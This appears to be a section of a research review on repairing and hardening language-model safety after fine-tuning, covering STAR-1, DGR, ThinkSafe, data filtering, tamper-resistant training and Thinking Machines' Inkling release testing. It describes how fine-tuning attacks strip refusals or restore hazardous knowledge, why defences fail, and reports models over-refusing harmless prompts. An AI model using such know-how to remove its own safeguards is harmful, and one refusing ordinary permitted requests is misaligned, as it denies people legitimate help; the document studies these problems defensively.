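Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, got similar safety gains from 1,000 strictly selected examples. They collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left 40,961. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories, such as self-harm and privacy. R1 then produced a trace and an answer for each request, given the written policy for the request's category. GPT-4o scored every response on whether it was safe, used only the relevant rules, and reasoned soundly. The 2,368 responses with full marks on all three were cut to 1,000, balancing categories and sources.

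Across the same five students, the share of safe responses rose by an average of 40.0 points, and reasoning accuracy fell by an average of 1.1 points. The 7B student lost the most accuracy, dropping from 60.4% to 57.4%, while the 32B student gained 1.3 points. On jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, the 32B student's safe responses rose from 58.4% to 93.6%.

Selection mattered far more than quantity. The next table gives the average share of safe responses for the two smallest students.

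| Training data | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 45.4% |
| SafeChain, 1,000 examples | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| SafeChain, 40,000 examples | 71.3% | 70.6% |
| STAR-1 method, 1,000 with middling scores | 76.0% | 83.9% |
| STAR-1, 1,000 with top scores | 90.3% | 93.3% |

STAR-1 also causes over-refusal. Two of the trained models refused about 31% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful requests as similar but harmless ones, had R1 answer them, and added 915 of the results to the training set. Refusals of harmless prompts fell to about 22%, but safety also fell by 3.7 points.

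### Training on unfamiliar text

Repairs therefore reduce accuracy by anywhere from 0 to 31 points, and two 2026 studies propose that the loss depends on how much the safety examples differ from the model's own writing. Fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in the training text, so the weights change more when the model initially assigns that text a low probability. Large changes can impair the model's reasoning because the same weights produce its mathematics.

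Measurements in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* fit the first part of this account. Zhang and colleagues calculated how hard different safety examples would push on the last layer of an 8B Llama model. The push was 58.6 for a fixed refusal, a similar 54.4 for an arbitrary fixed sentence, and only 7.3 for natural responses written for each request.

Huang and colleagues had already suggested that training on data familiar to the model might reduce accuracy less. One of DeepSeek's own distilled models generated SafeChain's traces, which could explain why training on SafeChain reduced the accuracy of DeepSeek's 32B distilled model so little. But it also improved that model's safety less than it improved s1.1-32B's.

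### DGR: rewriting the examples

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* by having the model rewrite existing safety data. Their method, DGR, gives the model each trace and asks it to "express this reasoning in your own words", then does the same with each answer. If a rewrite runs past 5,000 tokens or comments on the instructions instead of carrying them out, DGR keeps the original text. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the resulting data.

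One study applied safety training to s1.1-7B, whose average accuracy beforehand was 57.8%. The training datasets included DirectRefusal, STAR-1 and R1-ACT. The traces in R1-ACT first interpret a request, then assess its harm, then decide how to respond.

| Safety data | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, rewritten | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 77% |
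| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 58% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 20% |

Average safety on three tests stayed at 96% or higher in every case. Resistance to jailbreaks fell somewhat with rewritten DirectRefusal data, with the rate of safe responses on WildJailbreak dropping from 98.8% to 91.2%. In s1.1-32B, the safe-response rate fell from 91.6% to 82.0%, while accuracy rose from 47.0% to 60.1%. Accuracy was 68.4% before any safety training.

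Xie and colleagues also varied how many examples were rewritten in the model's own words. With 600 DirectRefusal examples, accuracy rose from 29.0% when none were rewritten to 66.4% when all were, and the model's answers to mathematics problems became more like the original model's. In a separate experiment, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as they added more examples in the original wording.

This is good evidence that rewriting helps, but unfamiliar wording does not seem to be the whole cause. Rewriting recovered only a fifth of the loss with STAR-1, and with all three full datasets, s1.1-7B still ended at least 9 points below where it started. DirectRefusal's examples are also all alike, so rewriting them adds variety and actual reasoning as well as a familiar style.

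Part of the measured loss may come from models failing to give a usable answer rather than from weaker reasoning. Xie and colleagues found that the trained models kept repeating stock phrases from the safety data, which they say explains why answers to mathematics problems changed so much. A model that responds to an equation with "I should not answer this question" scores zero on it, whatever its ability. Some scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, fell below chance, which suggests that models often failed to answer in the required form.

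The training settings could matter as much as the text. Huang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues, whose studies found the largest losses, both trained all the weights at a learning rate of 0.00005. Wang and colleagues used a fifth of that rate, and the RealSafe-R1 team a tenth. After training on the same STAR-1 examples, s1.1-7B lost 17 points, while DeepSeek's students lost about one. The text may also have been more like what DeepSeek's students already produced, since R1 wrote it. Separating these explanations would require changing the learning rate while keeping the model and data the same.

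In one of their smaller experiments, Xie and colleagues applied LoRA to a compressed copy of s1.1-7B, using the lower learning rate and the rewritten data. Safe responses rose from 38.3% to 98.7%, and accuracy rose slightly, to 59.2%. The matching run with the original wording left the safety scores unchanged, so it probably changed the model too little to be a fair comparison. Still, the successful run suggests that a model's safety can be repaired without reducing its accuracy.

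Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned s1.1-7B on only ten examples from each dataset. Average safety rose to between 88% and 98%, which supports the view that reasoning training leaves the knowledge behind refusals in place. But these models also refused between 48% and 70% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with none before this fine-tuning, so the few examples did not teach them when to refuse.

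### ThinkSafe: the model writes its own examples

Lee and colleagues' method, ThinkSafe, fine-tunes a model only on responses it wrote itself. The model writes refusals to harmful prompts after seeing a note that the prompt is harmful, and it answers harmless prompts without the note. Llama Guard filters all the responses, and the researchers leave the note out when they fine-tune the model.

They justify this with a short piece of mathematics. Let $p$ be the model's probabilities for every possible response to a prompt, and $\alpha$ the share of its responses that the safety filter accepts. Let $p^+$ be the model's own responses after filtering, with the unsafe ones gone and the others in their original proportions. For any training text $r$ made up only of accepted responses,

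$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r \,\|\, p) = -\log \alpha + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r \,\|\, p^+)$$

The left side is the distance between the training text and the model's present behaviour. The first term on the right is the distance due to giving up unsafe responses, which is the same for every choice of $r$. The second is the distance due to differing from the model's own safe responses, which is zero only when $r = p^+$. Training on the model's own safe responses therefore requires a smaller change than training on any other safe text.

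Suppose a model complies with a request 60% of the time, refuses briefly 30% of the time and refuses with an explanation 10% of the time. Its refusal rate is $\alpha = 0.4$, so a teacher that always refuses has a KL divergence from the model of at least $-\ln 0.4 \approx 0.92$. The teacher reaches this minimum if three in four of its refusals are brief, like the model's own. If three in four include an explanation instead, the divergence rises by $0.5 \ln 3 \approx 0.55$ to 1.47, even though the refusals are just as safe.

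The note about harm complicates this because it can change which kinds of refusal the model writes. Lee and colleagues prove that ThinkSafe's data are still closer to the model than a teacher's data if this distortion is smaller than the teacher's mismatch. They don't measure either quantity directly, but they report perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between at each step. For Qwen3-1.7B, it was 1.55 on ThinkSafe's data and 7.35 on STAR-1's.

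However, training a model on its own responses is not enough to make it safer. Lee and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on its own responses without the note, keeping a prompt only if all five sampled responses were safe, and the model became no safer. A prompt that the model answers safely half the time has only about a 3% chance ($0.5^5$) of passing that filter, so nearly all the training data came from prompts it already handled well.

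### What ThinkSafe achieved

The results were much better with the note. For Qwen3-8B, Lee and colleagues' combined safety score, which includes over-refusal and is better when lower, fell from 19.6% to 4.5%. Reasoning accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.4%, but over-refusal also rose, from 0.4% to 1.2%.

Swapping data between models provides the best evidence that training a model on its own text protects its reasoning. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on examples written by DeepSeek's 1.5B student, its reasoning accuracy fell by 22.6 points. The student's accuracy also fell when it trained on Qwen's examples, although Qwen is the better reasoner, so poor data cannot explain both losses. A 7B and an 8B model also lost accuracy when trained on each other's examples.

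But the form of the training text also matters. When the researchers deleted the reasoning traces from Qwen3-4B's own refusals and trained the model on what was left, its accuracy fell from 77.2% to 57.8%.

ThinkSafe was less effective on DeepSeek's students. After ThinkSafe training, the 8B student still gave harmful responses to 26.5% of StrongREJECT's requests, compared with 3.5% after training on STAR-1, though its reasoning accuracy was about 3 points higher with ThinkSafe. The 1.5B student's harmful-response rate fell only from 82.1% to 74.1%. Lee and colleagues warn that the method depends on safety knowledge the model already has, and most of these students started from base models with no safety training. A teacher can supply refusals that the student would not write itself.

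The comparisons with rival methods may overstate ThinkSafe's advantage. Lee and colleagues used LoRA for every method, but Wang and colleagues had trained all the weights. Both groups used Llama Guard to judge responses to StrongREJECT's requests. After STAR-1 training, DeepSeek's 7B student gave unsafe responses to 1.0% of them in Wang and colleagues' tests and 47.9% in Lee and colleagues'. Using Llama Guard both to filter ThinkSafe's data and to grade the results seems to matter less, because filtering with a different classifier gave nearly the same scores.

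Lee and colleagues compared this cost with that of two methods in which the model keeps writing new responses during training. One is GRPO, the RL algorithm behind R1, used here with rewards for safe and correctly formatted responses. The other is on-policy distillation, in which a copy of the model that sees the note acts as the teacher. All the runs used Qwen3-0.6B.

| Method | Hours | Safety score (lower is better) | Reasoning accuracy |
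|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | – | 48.2% | 45.0% |
| GRPO | 21.3 | 37.0% | 45.7% |
| On-policy distillation | 37.2 | 28.9% | 45.7% |
| ThinkSafe | 3.05 | 29.6% | 44.0% |
| ThinkSafe with a KL penalty | 3.45 | 26.4% | 45.5% |

The penalty keeps the model's token probabilities on harmless prompts close to their original values. ThinkSafe took about a seventh as long as GRPO, including data generation, because the model generates its examples only once. The time saving is convincing, but results from a 0.6B model are weak evidence of how well RL would restore safety in a large one.

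### How the repairs compare

Each method has results for a model with 32 billion parameters. The DirectRefusal and DGR figures below both come from Xie and colleagues.

| Method | Training examples | Model | Change in accuracy (points) | Unsafe responses to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | s1.1-32B | −21.4 | 60.0% → 8.4% |
| DirectRefusal with DGR | 1,000 | s1.1-32B | −8.3 | 60.0% → 18.0% |
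| STAR-1 | 1,000 | R1 student | +1.3 | 41.6% → 6.4% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 15,000 | R1 student | −1.1 | PAIR score 0.73 → 0.27 |
| ThinkSafe | Up to 40,000 | Qwen3-32B | +0.2 | 36.5% → 7.2% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the models, accuracy tests and judges differ. Judges and prompts can greatly change how safe a model appears. After training on R1-ACT, s1.1-7B gave safe responses to 98% of StrongREJECT requests according to Llama Guard, but harmful responses to 40% of BeaverTails questions according to another classifier.

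The percentages in the last column come from WildJailbreak, a fixed collection of prompts. PAIR adapts to the model it attacks, which made RealSafe-R1's test harder, and the other repairs might do worse against it. RealSafe-R1's instruction to R1 also seems to have mattered, since student models trained on R1's ordinary safe responses gained little protection against PAIR.

ThinkSafe, with low over-refusal and almost no loss of accuracy, looks like the best choice for a model that had good safety training before it learned to reason. STAR-1 with added harmless examples seems better for a model that never had any safety training.

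### Does restored safety last?

None of the studies of these five methods reports what happens when someone fine-tunes a repaired model again. Another round of training on mathematics or customer data could undo the repair, just as the first round undid the original safety training.

The closest evidence comes from ordinary models. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang and colleagues gave base models safety training and then fine-tuned them on harmless data. The safety training taught some models a fixed refusal and others natural responses that explained why each request was harmful. The table gives the rate of harmful responses on AdvBench.

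| Model and safety data | After safety training | After further fine-tuning | Share of safe responses kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed refusal | 49.3% | 74.8% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, natural responses | 28.8% | 58.7% | 58% |
| Mistral-7B, fixed refusal | 23.9% | 86.5% | 18% |
| Mistral-7B, natural responses | 10.5% | 70.1% | 33% |

Safety lasted better in models trained on natural responses, which is encouraging for DGR and ThinkSafe, but even these models lost between two fifths and two thirds of their safe responses.

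Refusals restored with small datasets, such as ten or a thousand examples, may also be lost in later fine-tuning. *LoX* (2025) trained models on different amounts of safety data and then on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. Afterwards, the attack success rate was 33% for the model trained on 22,500 safety examples and 15% for the one trained on 65,600.

A simple, direct test would be to fine-tune models repaired by each method on the same new set of reasoning problems, then measure refusals, over-refusal and accuracy again. Until someone does this, a developer who fine-tunes a repaired model should assume that it needs another repair. That repair can be quick, as STAR-1 training took 45 minutes for an 8B model on eight graphics processors. But once the weights are public, each person who trains the model further has to decide whether to repair it.

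## Can safety be built to withstand later training?

Developers can't repair copies that other people have downloaded and changed, so some researchers are trying to build safety that survives later training. They have tried leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data, training refusals against simulated attacks, and making safe responses a more natural part of how a model writes.

### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

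Refusals hide what a model knows without removing it. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* (2025) starts from the idea that even a fully jailbroken model is of little use to an attacker if it never learned the dangerous material. The researchers removed text that could help someone create a biological threat, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the remaining data. Their filter first flagged documents containing suspicious technical terms, which a classifier could then examine more closely. The main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of biology questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

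The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests and much worse on WMDP-Bio. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material by fine-tuning them on text related to biological threats. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier defences, added after pretraining, had withstood.

The computing cost of such an attack is small. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the total is about

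$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^9) \times (3 \times 10^8) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{19}$$

A graphics processor that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second would finish this training in under nine hours. Text is harder to get than computing power, because the attacker has to collect hundreds of millions of tokens on a subject that the developer tried to remove. An attacker with the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed could train for far longer than the researchers did.

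Another, simpler weakness of filtering is that models could still use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt. They therefore recommend combining filtering with other defences. Anyone who runs downloaded weights can connect the model to a search engine, and better web browsing was one of the main reasons OpenAI's altered gpt-oss improved at biology. Filtering also does little about requests that need no rare knowledge, such as writing a phishing message.

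### Why less biology data had no clear effect on gpt-oss

OpenAI also filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data for hazardous biology and cut several biology datasets by about half. To test whether this mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that does about as well on general tests but had the full biology data. With refusals trained out of both, the models got similar biology scores.

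Halving a dataset is very different from removing a subject. If 20 documents contain the same fact and a developer drops each with a probability of one half, the chance of losing all 20 is $0.5^{20}$, about one in a million. OpenAI's tests also included tasks such as troubleshooting experiments, where general reasoning can make up for missing facts. o4-mini differs from gpt-oss in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data. Wallace and colleagues did conclude, mildly reassuringly, that an attacker may not gain much quickly by giving gpt-oss more biology text.

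In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, finds OpenAI's result hard to reconcile with the positive ones and calls for more public research. According to EleutherAI, no developer that reports filtering data for safety has described its method, how much data it removed, or how this affected the model.

A commenter replying to O'Brien's post argues that a model that developers can so easily keep from dangerous knowledge can't be very intelligent, because a truly general intelligence that understood chemistry and biology could work out the rest. If so, filtering would fail on the most capable models, where it matters most. *Deep Ignorance* can't settle this, because its models are small and not trained to reason at length.

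Some evidence goes against the objection. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Filtering became more effective as models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, it slowed the learning of medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would. But a model of that size is far smaller than current open models, and the trend could change once a model can reason its way to missing facts.

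Filtering also takes useful knowledge away from legitimate users. Anthropic has tested an alternative called GRAM, which trains a model on everything but directs what it learns about each sensitive subject into a separate module. A developer could delete a module before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for vetted users. In one experiment with two million children's stories on 48 topics, a single GRAM model with different modules removed approximated five models that had each been trained without some of the topics.

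Anthropic ran an experiment on models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Deleting a module removed knowledge of a subject about as well as never training on it, and the model resisted relearning the subject about as well as one trained on data that excluded it. An "unlearning" method applied after training only suppressed the knowledge, and a little fine-tuning brought it back.

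### Training against simulated attacks

Developers can't change what a finished model learned in pretraining, so to protect it they have to make its safeguards harder to remove. The best-known attempt is tamper-resistant training (TAR), which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024).

TAR places one training loop inside another. The inner loop plays the attacker. It takes a copy of the model and fine-tunes it for a number of steps to undo the safeguard. The outer loop then measures how unsafe the attacked copy has become, and adjusts the original model so that the same attack would do less damage next time. If $\theta$ is the model's weights and $a(\theta)$ the weights after a simulated attack $a$, the loss is

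$$L(\theta) = \lambda_1 \, \mathbb{E}_{a}\big[ L_{\text{unsafe}}(a(\theta)) \big] + \lambda_2 \, L_{\text{ability}}(\theta)$$

The second term preserves general ability, and the two constants set the balance between the terms. Suppose one version of a model complies with 0% of harmful requests as released and 90% after an attack, while another complies with 3% as released and 20% after the attack. The first version would score better under ordinary safety training, but the second would score better under TAR.

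Tamirisa and colleagues reported that safeguards on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Their method worked better for suppressing hazardous knowledge than for preserving refusals, and it lowered the model's general ability.

The weakness is that the average over $a$ covers only the attacks the researchers chose to simulate. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues retested TAR and a similar defence and found that small changes to an attack, such as a different order of training examples or different training software, could make a defence fail after it had seemed to hold. The training had apparently made particular attacks harder without removing the underlying harmful capabilities.

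The number of steps a safeguard survives therefore means little by itself. A thousand steps at a very low learning rate may move the weights less than a hundred at an ordinary rate. Che and colleagues found in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) that as few as 16 steps could undo leading unlearning methods.

Researchers have still not solved the problem. In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) listed tamper-resistant training among the questions the lab wanted outsiders to study, with up to $50,000 in computing credits per project. The lab wants safeguards that withstand both deliberate attacks and ordinary training that accidentally weakens them, and it considers success against attacks not used in training a key test. It would also welcome proof that lasting protection is impossible beyond some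 limit.

### Refusals in the model's own words

Most people who weaken a model's refusals do so by accident, so a safeguard that survived only harmless fine-tuning would still be useful. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that stock refusals are easy to lose because they are so unlike the rest of a model's writing.

In an analysis of how models begin their responses, the most common five-word opening accounted for about 1% of responses to 1,000 harmless requests and more than 20% of responses to 1,000 harmful ones. Llama-3-8B-Instruct began half of its responses to the harmful requests with "I cannot provide information".

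The researchers then trained a model to answer every harmful request with one fixed refusal, or with one fixed unrelated sentence. It learned both equally fast, reproducing them almost perfectly within about 100 steps, even for harmful requests it had not seen. In each case, the model could succeed by linking a type of prompt to a fixed string, without learning why the request was dangerous.

To measure how unnatural a safe response is, they use its perplexity under the original model:

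$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left( -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right)$$

Here $y$ is the safety-trained model's response to a harmful prompt $x$, $T$ is its length in tokens, and $p_0$ denotes the original model's probabilities, before safety training. The perplexity would be 2.5 if the original model gave each token a probability of 0.4, and 20 if it gave each token a probability of 0.05.

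Zhang and colleagues trained three base models on 9,000 harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones, using different kinds of safe response. They then fine-tuned the models on 10,000 harmless examples. Each cell shows perplexity, then the share of safe responses kept on AdvBench.

| Base model | Stock refusals | Responses from an Instruct model | Explanations of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.4 / 50% | 2.4 / 68% | 2.5 / 58% |
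| Mistral-7B | 30.0 / 18% | 7.4 / 33% | 2.8 / 33% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.4 / 35% | 6.5 / 50% | 3.6 / 61% |

Stock refusals had the highest perplexity, and their effect lasted worst in all three models. The pattern is less clear for the other two types of response. Explanations lasted best in Llama, but in Qwen they kept a smaller share of their effect than an Instruct model's ordinary responses did. Training on explanations still left every model with the lowest rate of harmful responses at the end, partly because the models started out safer.

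Perplexity is therefore a useful but rough warning sign. Within each model, its correlation with the increase in harmfulness was between 0.49 and 0.67, so it accounts for a quarter to just under half of the variation. When the researchers pooled all the models and response types, the correlation fell to 0.28. Below a perplexity of about 3, making responses more natural helped little. Explanations also differ from stock refusals in length and in how closely they follow the request, and the experiments don't separate these effects.

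Two further results suggest that the approach has limits. When the researchers combined explanations with training the models to recover after starting a harmful answer, an idea from earlier work on shallow safety training, all three models ended up more harmful than with explanations alone. The researchers also tried preference training, which shows a model pairs of responses and makes the better one more likely. It left a Mistral model almost perfectly safe. After harmless fine-tuning, however, the model gave harmful responses to 71% of requests when the preferred responses were natural ones, and to 75% with ordinary preference data.

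### Safety learned during pretraining

If safe behaviour lasts longer when it fits a model's existing habits, the most thorough approach is to build it in while those habits form. To train SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, its developers rewrote mildly unsafe web pages to add context and turned the worst ones into refusals and educational articles. Unlike *Deep Ignorance*, this approach keeps dangerous subjects in the training data and teaches the model how to respond to them.

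In October 2026, Shang and colleagues tested whether other models could acquire this safety without the same expensive pretraining. They used on-policy distillation, with SafeLM as the teacher and an ordinary model as the student, and mixed in ordinary instruction data to preserve the student's abilities. They then fine-tuned each model on GSM8K's school mathematics problems and averaged its attack success rate over four tests.

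| Model with 1.7 billion parameters | ASR before | ASR after | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, with ordinary safety training added | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| Student, ordinary safety training only | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| Student, trained on SafeLM's text | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| Student, on-policy distillation from SafeLM | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |

Before fine-tuning, the student trained on SafeLM's text looked as safe as the on-policy student. Afterward, its attack success rate (ASR) was three times the on-policy student's, a difference that testing only the released models would have missed. On-policy distillation from a teacher with only ordinary safety training didn't help either, so the result depended on both the method and the teacher.

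SafeLM's durability is harder to interpret because it scored barely above guessing on two of the four ability tests. A model that weak may have little ability for further training to redirect. The on-policy student's result is clearer because it was as capable as the model with ordinary safety training and still kept more of its safety.

The benefit was smaller in larger students from the Llama family. After fine-tuning, distillation left the ASR 64% lower than ordinary safety training did in the 1.7B student, 38% lower in a 3B Llama model, and 29% lower in an 8B one. The Llama models divide text into different tokens than the teacher does, so the researchers matched up stretches of text and compared the probabilities over those. With a cruder matching method, distillation left the 3B model less safe than ordinary safety training did.

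Shang and colleagues also replaced part of the mathematics data with unsafe questions and answers, then tested the 1.7B models on 500 other harmful questions. The ASR on this harder test with no harmful training data was 21.4% for the on-policy student and 38.4% for the student with ordinary safety training. When 10% of the data were harmful, the rates rose to 51.0% and 57.4%, and at 20% the on-policy student's advantage disappeared. SafeLM reached only 23.2% with 20% harmful data and 40.8% with 40%. Distillation evidently passed on some resistance to accidental damage but much less of SafeLM's resistance to deliberate attack.

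The researchers tried the same method with missing knowledge, using a *Deep Ignorance* model as the teacher and a 7-billion-parameter model called Zephyr as the student. After GSM8K fine-tuning, the student's score on the dangerous-biology test rose only from 31.3% to 32.0%. With an existing unlearning method, it rose from 28.1% to 36.3%. However, fine-tuning on school mathematics is a weaker test than fine-tuning on biology, which is what an attacker would do.

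### Tests on large reasoning models

The encouraging results come almost entirely from small models that were not trained to write long reasoning traces.

| Method | Largest model tested | Reasoning model? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents (*Deep Ignorance*) | 6.9 billion parameters | No |
| Filtering individual tokens | 1.8 billion | No |
| Removable modules (GRAM) | 5 billion | No |
| Tamper-resistant training (TAR) | 8 billion | No |
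| Natural safety responses | 8 billion | No |
| Pretraining safety passed on by distillation | 8 billion | No |
| Cutting biology data by half (gpt-oss) | 120 billion | Yes |

The method had no clear effect on the only large reasoning model in the table, although OpenAI tried a much weaker form of filtering than the smaller studies did. The evidence is also limited by the fine-tuning data, not only by model size. The last two studies of refusals used everyday instructions or school mathematics with short worked solutions. Such solutions did little damage to Llama-2's refusals in earlier experiments, while long reasoning traces can do a great deal. A method that withstands fine-tuning on GSM8K could therefore still fail when someone distils R1's traces into the model.

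### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Without a proven way to make safety last, a developer of a large open model has to decide whether the model would be acceptable after others alter it. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) announced such a model on 15 July. The model has 975 billion parameters, uses 41 billion of them for each token, and lets users adjust how long it reasons. The lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) followed on 30 July with a 276-billion-parameter version that performs about as well.

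Thinking Machines Lab tested both models for dangerous knowledge and skills, for misuse in conversation and with software tools, and for harmful requests in text, images and audio. The tests of harmful requests covered 17 languages and paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that resembled them. The *Inkling Model Card* also describes tests for flattery, manipulation and encouraging delusions. In all three areas of misuse, the company found results in line with those of other open models.

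Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous weapons and hacking abilities, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. The company also fine-tuned the models to find their worst-case capabilities, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

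The company acknowledges that matching existing models is "important but not sufficient". It therefore also considered whether Inkling's ability to process images and sound, or how easily it can be customised, would make harmful abilities easier to use. Its main argument still rests on marginal risk, so the same standard would have permitted a riskier Inkling once Z.ai had published GLM-5.3.

For models that do advance the frontier, Thinking Machines Lab hopes to separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence. It is interested in filtering pretraining data and in making changes after pretraining, but describes both as research questions. Through its grants programme, the lab suggests one approach for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders use many of the same skills. Researchers would fine-tune a model mainly on defensive work, such as sorting and fixing flaws, and measure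 how much it improved at both defence and attack. The lab warns that if the model improved more at defence, its attack skills might only be suppressed and would return once an attacker trained it further.

The company argues for staged release because defenders need to work with capable models to prepare for them, but wider access also gives more people the chance to misuse them. Widening access gradually gives defenders time to fix the flaws a model could exploit, after which a model that is too risky to publish today may become acceptable. The stages have to be short, because lessons from an old model soon lose their value.

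Hosted fine-tuning lets a developer see how customers' training affects a model's safety while the developer can still withdraw the model. According to *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab let customers use and fine-tune the new model on its own service from 5 November 2026, but kept the weights private until external testers had finished. The company planned to publish the weights the following week. A week may be long enough to complete a set of tests, but it gives defenders little time to act on the results.
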